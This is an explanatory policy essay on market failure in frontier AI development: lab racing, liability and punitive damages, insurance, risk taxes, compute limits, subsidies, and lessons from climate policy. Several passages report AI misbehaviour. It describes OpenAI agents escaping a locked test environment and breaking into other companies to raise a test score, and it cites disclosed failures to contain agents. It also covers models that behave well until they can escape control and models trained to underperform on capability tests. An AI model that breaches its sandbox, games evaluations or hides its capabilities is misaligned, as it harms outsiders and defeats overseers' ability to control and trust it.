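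People's statements about their motives are useful evidence, but most of these people have something to gain. A company that has cut its testing would rather credit automation, while a tester who wants more time may find it easier to blame competition than a particular manager. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said "intense competitive pressure" kept their employers from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They know these companies well, and the number of signatures is hard to dismiss. But people who stay in well-paid jobs they consider dangerous also have a reason to believe that nobody could stop alone.

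Nobody can observe how long OpenAI would have tested o3 if Google and xAI had not existed. But if companies published the planned and actual length of their tests, researchers could check whether tests got shorter after a rival's unexpected release and stayed the same after an expected one. They would also need to know how many tests each company ran and what it found, because a shorter test isn't necessarily worse.

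### Weaker rules and uneven grades

Within a week of the Financial Times report, OpenAI changed its safety framework and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Competition might explain the change, since dropping tests saves time. OpenAI might also have lowered its estimate of the danger, or believed it could deal with manipulation better after release.

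Companies across the industry have weakened other rules too. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached dangerous limits. Some of them tied their pledges to what competitors did, and that written link is more direct evidence of competitive pressure than a launch date. The same four companies gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. A firm might do that to keep up with a rival, but military contracts are attractive even without a rival, and governments had begun asking for the technology.

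Safety ratings give a broader picture, though they weren't designed to measure the effects of competition. In the institute's December 2025 ratings, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C+ or C, while xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba received a D or D−. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that a lack of regulation had allowed competition to override precautions. By July 2026 Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

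Both companies were in the same industry during those months, so competition alone can't explain why they moved in opposite directions, and management must matter too. The leading developers also got the best grades, which fits the 2013 model's prediction that teams who know they are strong take more care. But leading developers can afford more safety staff, and the reviewers rewarded companies for publishing their policies, which larger firms may find easier. The ranks are also relative, so Meta could have moved up partly because others got worse.

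### Companies that held back

Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 because, according to Amodei, it wasn't sure that it wanted to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. We would expect this sequence if competition pushes companies to release sooner, since Anthropic launched only after a rival had entered the market. But ChatGPT also showed how many people wanted a chatbot, which would have made a launch more attractive even to a company with no rivals. Amodei's explanation for the delay also flatters his company. A young firm might also have waited because its product wasn't ready or it had too few computers to serve the public.

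Intense competition has not always led companies to strip out safety measures. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. However, the companies still released the models, and a safeguard that blocks a few dangerous requests costs much less than a delay. They may also have feared lawsuits, new regulation or the publicity that would follow an attack.

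Holding back an entire model is more expensive. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, which it had not released, had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Safety is an obvious reason to withhold such a model, but the model might also be unfinished or too expensive to run. Anthropic could still use it internally, so withholding a model doesn't necessarily slow research.

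In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause the training of its own models. OpenAI therefore stopped for a time without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which competition is supposed to make very difficult. But the accident had already happened, and OpenAI could have been blamed for more break-ins if it had continued, so it had a much stronger reason to stop than a company whose own tests only suggest a danger.

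## Can liability and insurance make developers pay for the risk?

The companies that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026 could identify the culprit, add up their losses and sue under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts, from car crashes to faulty products. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil, a law professor, explains how the threat of lawsuits internalises the cost of harming others. Drivers who expect to pay for anyone they hit have a reason to slow down, stay off their phones and skip unnecessary trips. An AI developer that expected to pay for harm to outsiders would likewise have a reason to take care. The government wouldn't need to know which precautions work. Weil considers this the main advantage over regulation, since even the leading labs don't yet know how to build safe systems.

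### Paying for carelessness or paying for harm

Most injured people have to prove that the other party was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the injurer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger as examples, and wants the same rule for frontier AI.

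Suppose a developer can run standard tests, which courts regard as reasonable care, and can also add a new method that no competitor uses. The numbers are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm to outsiders | Developer's total cost under negligence | Developer's total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
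| Standard tests | 10 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Standard tests and new method | 30 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Under negligence, the developer runs the standard tests and stops, because it then owes nothing for the remaining $40 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it also adopts the new method. The choice of rule can also change whether the developer releases the system. If the release would earn $35 million before safety and liability costs, a developer under negligence goes ahead and keeps $25 million. Under strict liability, it would lose $5 million, so it holds the system back, which is better for society unless outsiders would gain more than $5 million from the release.

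Courts are supposed to decide negligence by asking whether further care would have cost less than the harm it prevented, but according to Trout they mostly compare the defendant with the rest of its industry. If all developers skipped the same precaution, each could therefore cite the others as evidence that it had acted reasonably, and a race to the bottom would lower the legal standard too.

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if it makes insuring them against injury much more expensive and the added safety is worth less than the extra cost. This objection is stronger for everyday injuries than for catastrophes, which existing policies mostly exclude anyway.

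### Charging for disasters that nearly happened

Nobody can collect full damages after extinction, after a disaster that stops the courts from working, or from a bankrupt company. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such cases. He proposes that courts collect the money earlier, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have gone much worse. The court would add punitive damages, an award beyond the victim's own loss, to cover the risk of the disaster that didn't happen.

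In one of Weil's examples, a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $1 billion, none of which Weil's scheme would leave for a lawsuit after the disaster. Suppose that the same system has a 5% chance of a smaller accident that does $20 million of damage. To make the developer's expected payment match the expected loss, the punitive award M has to satisfy

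0.05 · M = $1 billion

so M is $20 billion, a thousand times the victim's own loss. The rule is to divide the expected uncollectable harm by the probability of a near miss. A developer that foresaw the award would treat the catastrophe as a $1 billion cost of releasing the system.

American law would make such an award hard to obtain. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A punitive award of nine times the compensation would be $180 million. The developer's expected payment, including compensation, would then be $10 million, about 1% of the expected harm.

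Weil's example also includes a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. For the eight billion people now alive, that adds an expected loss of $80 billion and raises the punitive award to about $1.6 trillion. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, so the award for a near miss would bankrupt it. Anthropic could pay only if the probability of a near miss were above 8%, assuming it could turn its entire value into cash. Weil's scheme therefore works best when small accidents are much more likely than the disasters whose risk they are used to penalize.

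### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award and so isn't deterred by them. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has advised the White House on AI, in which a malicious user carries out a cyberattack with an Anthropic model and does $5 trillion of damage. Ball valued Anthropic at $800 billion, so it would be insolvent long before it had paid in full. Ball concludes that companies have little incentive to avoid such harms if doing so costs them money now.

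Baker thinks this goes too far, because the company, like the imaginary firm with $500 billion, still has its own value to lose. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and a $400 billion claim would be enough to destroy the company, then in Baker's model the company spends $13.3 million on prevention, when the best amount would be $35.2 million.

Weil's reply is to find out how much harm developers can insure against and count any harm above that limit in the punitive award. He put the limit of current policies at about $10 billion. If a developer could buy $100 billion of cover, it would face ordinary damages up to that amount. This approach works for a $5 trillion attack only if near misses happen first and the awards for them are small enough for the developer to pay.

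Trout doubts that judgment-proofness is the main problem, although his earlier papers treated it that way. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most $20 billion for one company. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid that much themselves, but many start-ups probably couldn't. Anthropic, which he valued at $60 billion, has since grown enormously. Trout also thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, because competition for the market and overconfidence influence them more. That is a good reason not to rely on asset requirements alone, but it doesn't solve the problem of compensating the victims of a $5 trillion attack.

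### Proving what caused the harm

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless, but they still have to prove that the AI system caused their injury. If a criminal made a poison with help from a chatbot and a library book, a court would have to decide whether the chatbot made a difference.

When several companies share responsibility for a system, Weil argues that victims could sue all of them and, in many American states, collect the full amount from any one, which would then recover the others' shares. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposed a simpler rule for a narrow set of catastrophes, under which only the developer would be liable.

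Juries would also have to estimate the risk of a disaster that never happened, a risk on which experts disagree by orders of magnitude. Weil replies that juries needn't be accurate in each case so long as they are right on average. Suppose the correct award is $20 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $5 billion or $35 billion. The developer still expects to pay $20 billion. But if it can pay at most $20 billion, its expected payment falls to $12.5 billion, so inaccurate juries weaken deterrence when companies can't afford the largest awards.

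### Near misses that never come

Some accidents might count as near misses. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks that summer. But more capable systems may give less warning. Weil's Noema essay describes a system that reveals its misalignment early, while the damage is still limited, though he accepts that a system with a better understanding of its situation might behave well until it could escape human control.

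Liability could even encourage developers to prevent only the small accidents that warn of a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a $5 million filter that prevented the small accidents would save the developer the $1 billion it expects to pay in punitive damages, even if the catastrophe remained just as likely. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes that courts give heavy weight to an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk of catastrophe falls when a developer makes the small harm 1% less likely. The developer would owe no punitive damages for an accident if the best way to prevent it would not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

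This removes the reward for hiding warnings but gives developers no reason to prevent catastrophes that have no related near misses. Weil concedes that liability deters large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. He is unsure whether any politically feasible policy would do much about large incidents that aren't.

Liability also doesn't cover some of the harm caused by the race between developers. In a post for LawAI, Weil writes that it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to make a lab that advances the frontier pay for the harm its rivals do as they rush to keep up. The policy researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until the government regulates AI. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that tort law should have the leading role because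 it directly addresses the harm to outsiders.

### Paying before the accident

An insurer charges for the risk while the developer is still taking it, whereas a lawsuit comes after the harm, when the company may have nothing left to pay with. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a policy covering a few hundred million dollars in losses from AI catastrophes would cost about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. On a $300 million policy, a developer that took enough care to be charged 6% instead of 10% would save $12 million.

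A judgment-proof developer has no reason to buy such a policy, because it would be paying to cover losses it could otherwise leave to its victims. The framework Weil presented at the Berkman Klein Center therefore requires developers to carry insurance, and more of it as their models become more dangerous. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) prefers insurers to safety auditors chosen by developers, because insurers risk their own capital on their judgements.

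But insurance can also make people less careful, because somebody else pays for the accident. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers reduce harm only if their inspections, conditions and prices outweigh it. LawAI gives some encouraging examples, including Philadelphia's fire insurers, who promoted brick buildings in the 1700s, and American car insurers, who lobbied for airbags.

Trout finds that insurers are most useful against rare, large accidents that hurt outsiders. The studies he reviews suggest that insurance reduced harm from oil spills and leaking storage tanks but sometimes increased harm from small, frequent pollution. Insurers also do more to prevent accidents when they specialise in one industry and sell a few very large policies. Insurers owned by their customers do particularly well, because firms that prevent accidents get the savings back.

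Insurers do badly when harm appears decades later, as it did with asbestos, because the company responsible may no longer exist. If courts require proof of negligence, an insurer may find it cheaper to help its customer avoid blame than to prevent accidents. Trout cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who hid damning information. Insurers also cannot price a danger they haven't thought of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they usually covered terrorism in standard policies for no extra charge. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

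These findings make Trout sceptical of a rule that requires many AI companies to hold around $100 million of cover for all sorts of accidents. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, and the largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. He would require only the few frontier developers to buy cover for named catastrophes, perhaps $2 billion or more. Insurers probably wouldn't offer much more than $500 million by themselves, so he wants the government to encourage developers to form a jointly owned insurer. If they don't, the government would make the insurance industry pool its money, and he wants it to threaten this in advance.

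Even $2 billion is little compared with Ball's $5 trillion attack. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 10,000, the insurer's expected loss is $200,000 and society's is $500 million, so an accurate premium would reflect only 0.04% of the danger. Trout's argument also relies on insurers being able to refuse cover until a developer adopts particular precautions. He expects measures against insurable catastrophes to help against larger ones too. This is plausible when the measure is better security, but less so when the danger is a system that behaves well until it can do irreversible harm.

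Other proposals are meant to cover larger losses. Benjamin Gil Friedman, writing for the Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make all frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that exceeds what one of them can pay. If a company with $500 billion caused $1.2 trillion of damage and two rivals split the rest equally, each rival would owe $350 billion. Friedman argues in Lawfare that this shared exposure would give firms a strong reason to monitor one another. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes bonds whose buyers would help pay for a catastrophe. Developers with worse safety practices would pay higher interest on them. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would have the government charge developers compulsory fees based on experts' estimates of the risk, much like a Pigouvian tax.

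### What nuclear power did

Private insurers were unwilling to cover America's first commercial nuclear plants, and utilities hesitated to build them without insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains. Insurers formed a pool to provide the first layer of cover. If an accident costs more, all reactor operators contribute, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. This second layer resembles Friedman's proposal, except that it has a limit.

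European countries that joined the Paris Convention split the cost of a nuclear accident among several parties. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists minimums of €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at ¥21.5 trillion, or about $190 billion. The three European minimums combined would have covered less than 1% of that.

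A liability cap makes insurance available, but it leaves the operator with no financial reason to prevent damage above the limit. Nuclear insurers judged the risk below the cap well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation, whereas a government report had estimated once in 20,000. Trout notes that later accident records supported the insurers. Insurers also inspect each plant and charge more for those with worse engineering.

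Copying this for AI would be harder. A meltdown is easy to recognise, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident. The nuclear scheme also spreads the cost across roughly 90 American reactors. Five frontier developers could match its $16 billion by contributing $3.2 billion each, but they would need $1 trillion each to cover Ball's attack scenario.

### The law in late 2026

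In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove their claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

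The EU still has its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A company is strictly liable if a defect kills or injures someone, damages their private property or destroys their personal data. Judges can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. However, a company can usually escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence might protect a developer in the cases that worry AI safety researchers most, where a system fails in a way nobody had foreseen.

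American victims of AI harm mostly rely on state tort law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose teenage son had killed himself to pursue her lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, and treated its app as a product for claims about its design. The ruling was preliminary and concerned a single death, but it opens a way to sue over defects in AI. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though victims still have to prove causation.

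Illinois, by contrast, considered a bill that would have given AI companies broad protection from liability, and OpenAI withdrew its support for it in May (X-Risk Daily, 2026). The state has since enacted a different bill, SB 315. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, it combines transparency rules like those of California and New York with outside audits of whether developers follow their own safety policies. Audit reports could help victims prove negligence, but the fines in such laws are too small to make a developer pay for a catastrophe. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

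In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal right to sue over defective AI products. A 269-page draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 focuses on oversight instead. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the bill would license auditors and require frontier developers to hire them. Weil doesn't object to safety rules as such, but he warns that judges sometimes rule that a regulatory law displaces tort claims, so he wants any such law to state expressly that victims can still sue.

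## Can taxes, subsidies or limits correct the incentive?

A Pigouvian tax, like an insurance premium, would charge the developer before any harm occurred. Nobody would have to prove who caused the harm, but the government would have to estimate the danger.

The imaginary firm from earlier would bear $500 billion of a $50 trillion catastrophe. The right tax is the remaining $49.5 trillion multiplied by the probability of catastrophe. If the risk each year were the 0.2% the firm was content with, the firm would owe $99 billion a year. Spending another $4.6 billion on safety would cut the bill to about $1 billion, so the firm would spend it. A flat charge of $99 billion would raise more money but would give the firm no reason to become safer, because it would owe the same amount whatever it did.

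### What the government could measure

Nobody can measure that probability directly, so most proposals tax something easier to count. Computing power is the obvious candidate. Companies keep records of it, and the EU's AI Act uses the number of operations in a training run as a rough sign of a model's capability and risk, as President Biden's 2023 order on AI did.

Companies can avoid such a tax in several ways. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that a large company can build its own data centre if the tax applies to rented computing time, or move its work abroad if the tax applies to data centres. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing tokens (the pieces of text a model produces), objects that a company can also get the same result from fewer operations. If it halves the computation needed to produce 1,000 tokens, it halves its tax on operations. Likewise, a model trained twice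 as efficiently could be just as dangerous but incur half the tax.

Tokens and sales are easy to measure because companies already bill for them. But a tax on deployment would miss training and companies' internal use of their models. For example, it would not have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a test, because no customer was being billed. Such a tax would also make serving customers less profitable, which might lead companies to shift computing power towards research.

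A tax based on capability would track the danger more closely. Officials could charge more for models that score highly on tests of, say, hacking or biology, but a company could train its model to do badly on those tests or hide its strongest model. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns of a similar problem with tax exemptions for models that score well on safety, since a firm can pass the test while doing little to reduce the risk.

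That leaves charging for an assessed probability of disaster, which Pigou's argument requires and Trout's proposed fees would approximate. Assessors could examine test results, security and safety plans, but they would have to use judgement to turn these into a number. They would also depend on evidence from the developer, which could hide an alarming result or avoid running an experiment that might produce one. Charging the highest rate to developers that skip such experiments would make skipping them less tempting.

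*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts that computing power and cost can be poor proxies for risk, but argues that they may be the only workable ones until governments can evaluate AI systems well. That is a good argument for light requirements such as registration, where a badly placed threshold does little damage, but a weaker one for a tax large enough to change what companies build.

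### Fixing the price or the quantity

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman asked when a government should tax a harmful activity and when it should limit the amount. If the government knows both the harm and what companies gain, the choice doesn't matter, because for every tax there is a limit with the same result. The choice matters when the government has to act before it knows the companies' gains. A tax then fixes the price of the activity but leaves the amount uncertain, while a limit fixes the amount but may prevent activity whose gain to companies exceeds the harm.

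Suppose AI companies buy units of computing power for frontier research. The last of q units earns them 80 − 4q billion dollars if research turns out moderately profitable, and 120 − 4q if it turns out highly profitable. The two cases are equally likely. Companies keep adding units until the next one would earn less than the tax, so they use these amounts:

| Policy | Moderate profits | High profits |
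|---|---|---|
| Tax of $40 billion a unit | 10 units | 20 units |
| Tax of $80 billion a unit | 0 units | 10 units |
| Limit of 10 units | 10 units | 10 units |
| Limit of 15 units | 15 units | 15 units |

If every unit does $40 billion of expected harm to outsiders, the $40 billion tax is right whether profits are moderate or high, because companies use a unit only when it earns at least as much as the harm. The best limit, 15 units, is five too many when profits are moderate and five too few when they are high, and either mistake wastes $50 billion.

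Now suppose that the first ten units are harmless, but each further unit does $500 billion of expected harm because the systems may escape control. A limit of ten units is right whether profits turn out high or moderate, and no single tax rate works as well. With the $40 billion tax, companies go ten units past the threshold if profits are high, which does $5 trillion of expected harm to outsiders. An $80 billion tax prevents this, but if profits are moderate, it also stops $600 billion worth of harmless research.

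When profits and harm change at a steady rate, Weitzman's formula gives the average advantage of the best tax over the best limit:

σ²(c − b) / 2c²

Here c is how fast the profit from another unit falls, b is how fast the harm from another unit rises, and σ² is the variance of the government's error about profits. With constant harm, c is 4, b is 0 and σ² is 400, so the tax is better by $50 billion. If b were 8, the limit would be better by the same amount. Steeply rising harm therefore favours a limit. Pizer (2002) made a similar point about greenhouse gases in *Climate Change Catastrophes*. Most studies had favoured taxes on the assumption that the benefits of cuts were proportional to their size.

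*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the rule to each of several governments whose pollution crosses borders, provided their uncertainties are independent. But each government considers only its own costs and benefits. The harm to one country usually rises less steeply than the harm to the world, so a country might choose a tax where a limit would be better for everyone.

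The case for a limit also depends on knowing roughly where the threshold is. Suppose that crossing it causes a one-time harm of $5 trillion, and that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 units. Each unit then has a 1% chance of crossing it, so the expected harm is a constant $50 billion a unit and a tax is again better. *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty* (Hill, 2024) points out that Weitzman's result assumes regulators can put probabilities on costs and damages. Regulators have little basis for doing so with AI. A government might still choose a limit to avoid the worst outcome, but Weitzman's formula alone wouldn't justify that choice.

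Tradable permits fix the total amount of an activity and let the market set the price. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes them for AI, with the aim of rewarding efficiency and making AI more accessible and sustainable. They would be less suitable for catastrophic risk if the danger depends on the largest single system, because one developer could buy everyone else's permits and build a more dangerous system without raising the total. The limit would then have to apply to each system separately.

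### A tax on racing labs

One of Gan's counterfactuals can be read as a tax, though he doesn't model one. Suppose each lab paid a tax exactly equal to the harm its research risks causing its two rivals, so that it counted the whole loss to the three labs instead of only its own third. Each lab would cut capability research from 50% of its computing power to 3.1%, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%. The risk would remain well above the 6% that Gan finds under a common rule because the labs would still be competing for the commercial prize.

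A higher tax could offset the contest too. By Gan's equilibrium condition, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if each had to count eleven times the loss that its research risks for all three. The model excludes losses to the public, however. If each lab stood to lose $500 billion in a $50 trillion catastrophe, the total loss would be about 33 times the three labs' combined loss. Losses to the public could therefore justify a tax high enough to slow the labs even further, although the government would also have to count what the public would lose by getting useful AI later.

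### Taxing a technology before anyone knows the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that spreads through the economy sector by sector and may turn out to have disastrous uses. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so there is value in waiting. The right tax on a sector, as a share of what it produces with the new technology, is

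μλη(δ − γ) / (ρ − g)

The believed probability that a disaster will ever happen is μ, and the yearly rate at which it would arrive is λ. The chance that the sector could not then abandon the technology is η. Damage to society is δ times the sector's output, and firms bear γ of that damage. The discount rate is ρ, and the technology's growth rate is g.

The paper's illustrative values are 20% for μ, 5% for λ, 50% for η, 4% for ρ and 2.6% for g. In a sector where δ is 4 and γ is 2, the tax starts at 71% of output and falls to 30% after 20 years without a disaster. If the technology grows at 3.8% instead of 2.6%, the initial tax is five times the sector's output, which amounts to a ban. A technology that improves faster would do more damage later, so society should adopt it more slowly, reaching full adoption in almost 60 years at the higher growth rate and about 40 at the lower one.

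These taxes differ by sector, and a single rate can lead sectors to adopt the technology in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation made with AI, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax would not stop those companies from being among the first to adopt the technology. If sector-by-sector taxes are impractical, the government can still help by banning the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk is low enough. However, the chance of disaster in this model doesn't depend on how many sectors adopt the technology, so the results apply better to the use of AI than to a race to build it.

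A tax on the harm that actually occurs can also fail to stop a release if the developer thinks harm is less likely than officials do. Suppose a release would earn a developer $10 billion, and officials think it has a 5% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. If the developer puts the chance at 0.5%, it expects to pay only $5 billion in tax, so it goes ahead. An up-front tax based on the officials' estimate would cost $50 billion and stop it.

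Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that even the up-front tax can go wrong when a developer can first test its system on a small group. An optimistic developer expects the test to succeed, so it values the test too highly and exposes too many people. To correct this with a tax, the government would need to know the developer's beliefs, which the developer could misreport to lower its tax. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator require a test of limited size and then decide whether to allow a wider release. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 was a voluntary version of the first step. But the test is useful only if the developer can withdraw the system afterwards. The paper's model implies that if a release is irreversible, a system whose expected harm exceeds its benefits shouldn't be released even to the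 test group.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds in another model that liability and other measures applied after the harm often work better than restrictions imposed in advance. This is more plausible for harms that leave the company able to pay damages and the courts able to function.

### Subsidies and prizes

A tax on computing power also makes safety research more expensive, because it uses the same chips. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide their computing power between performance and safety. Let α be the percentage by which the odds of avoiding a disaster improve when safety gets 1% more computing power. Let β be the percentage by which performance improves when it gets 1% more, and θ the percentage by which the odds worsen when performance improves by 1%. If two identical developers face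 a higher price, they become safer only if

θ > α / β

If α and β are both one half, halving both kinds of computing power improves the odds of avoiding a disaster by 41% when θ is 2 but worsens them by 29% when θ is 0. A tax on computing power could therefore make AI more dangerous if more capable systems are no harder to make safe. Exempting safety research from the tax would avoid this, but it would reward companies for relabelling other work as safety research.

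Jensen and colleagues also find that a moderate subsidy can backfire. If one developer is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival, giving it cheaper computing power may lead the rival to cut more corners to keep up. An enormous subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without losing. But this assumes that the developer cares about winning and not about finishing sooner. It would also mean that the government chooses the winner.

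Paying for safety research directly is more promising. In the earlier example of five developers, nobody would pay for the second, third and fourth $10 million projects, which were worth only $9 million, $6 million and $3 million to each developer. Subsidies of slightly more than $1 million, $4 million and $7 million would get all three done. These subsidies would total about $12 million, and the group would gain another $60 million after the projects' costs. But a developer would also ask for money for the first project, which it would have funded anyway.

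Racing can undo part of the benefit of more safety research. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety research rises from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs increase capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%. This probably exaggerates the effect of racing, because it leaves no computing power for customers, whose payments the model ignores. The labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If it produces 25% more knowledge, the risk falls to 63% at the old pace but only to 66% once the labs speed up.

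With a prize, the government pays only for success and doesn't have to pick the researchers in advance. Prizes work best when success is easy to check, as when someone finds a way past a model's safeguards. A prize for an AI system that will never turn against its developers would be much harder to judge, since a system could behave well throughout the test and still turn on them later. Prizes can also lead researchers to hide partial results from rivals, so the rules might need to reward early publication.

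### What governments tax now

No government appears to tax AI according to its risk of catastrophe. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes as apparently the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental repairs, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes data centres' energy use into account.

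Such taxes could still pay for safety work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology received at least $55 million for AI research in the 2026 budget, with up to $10 million for the federal centre that tests advanced models. A tax on the industry could provide steadier funding, and Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a special budget procedure. But Congress can spend the money on something else unless the law reserves it for oversight. Also, none of these proposals would charge a careful developer less than a careless one of the same size.

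## How far does the comparison with climate change hold?

Proposed taxes on dangerous AI are usually modelled on a carbon tax, and writers on AI have borrowed much else from climate policy. The economist Nicholas Stern, who reviewed climate change for the British government in 2006, called it the greatest market failure ever seen. People who burn coal get the heat and power, while the whole world shares the damage.

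Most people who compare AI with climate change want governments to act. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* calls AI "climate change on steroids", because it also poses a global and perhaps irreversible risk, but within years instead of decades. It uses the comparison to ask Congress to legislate. The Ethics Centre notes that climate change has a scientific panel, a treaty and, in Australia, compulsory company disclosures, whereas AI has little more than some underfunded safety institutes. Fortune (2023) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that AI could "end up being more urgent" than climate change. He added that the remedy for warming was obvious ("just stop burning carbon"), while nobody knew what to do about AI.

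### What carries over

The strongest likeness is free-riding between countries. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, models countries that differ only in size. A country pays the full cost of cutting its emissions but gets only part of the benefit. Acting alone, it therefore behaves as if the price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide were

θ · γ

where γ is the damage that one more tonne does to the world and θ is the country's share of world output. Ten equal countries would each count a tenth of the damage, so the average carbon price would be 10% of the efficient one. With countries' actual sizes, it would be about 12%.

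By the same reasoning, a government with a quarter of the world's output would count a quarter of the economic loss from an AI catastrophe. If the United States counted deaths among its own people instead, it would count about 4% of the deaths from human extinction. The imaginary firm with $500 billion counted 1% of the loss from a $50 trillion catastrophe. Governments therefore have better incentives than companies, but still poor ones.

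Nordhaus also describes free-riding over time, in which people enjoy cheap fuel today and leave the damage to later generations. Those generations also have no say in today's decisions about AI.

Resources borrows another argument from Martin Weitzman, who held that unlikely but extreme outcomes could justify strong climate policy. If there is a 99% chance that warming costs 2% of world income and a 1% chance that it costs all of it, the unlikely case accounts for a third of the expected loss. The argument applies easily to AI, but in both cases the answer depends on a small probability that nobody can measure well.

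### No equivalent of a tonne

A tonne of carbon dioxide has roughly the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so countries can agree on a price of, say, $25 a tonne and let each government choose how to reach it. AI risk has no such unit, which makes coordination harder. Two governments could report the same total computing power but have created very different dangers.

But climate policy has needed more than a good unit of measurement. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a blog post, points out that carbon pricing has been hard to enact and that many permit schemes are full of loopholes. Most progress came from a patchwork of efficiency standards, subsidies, research grants and rebates. Governments could assemble a similar patchwork for AI without first agreeing on how to measure the risk.

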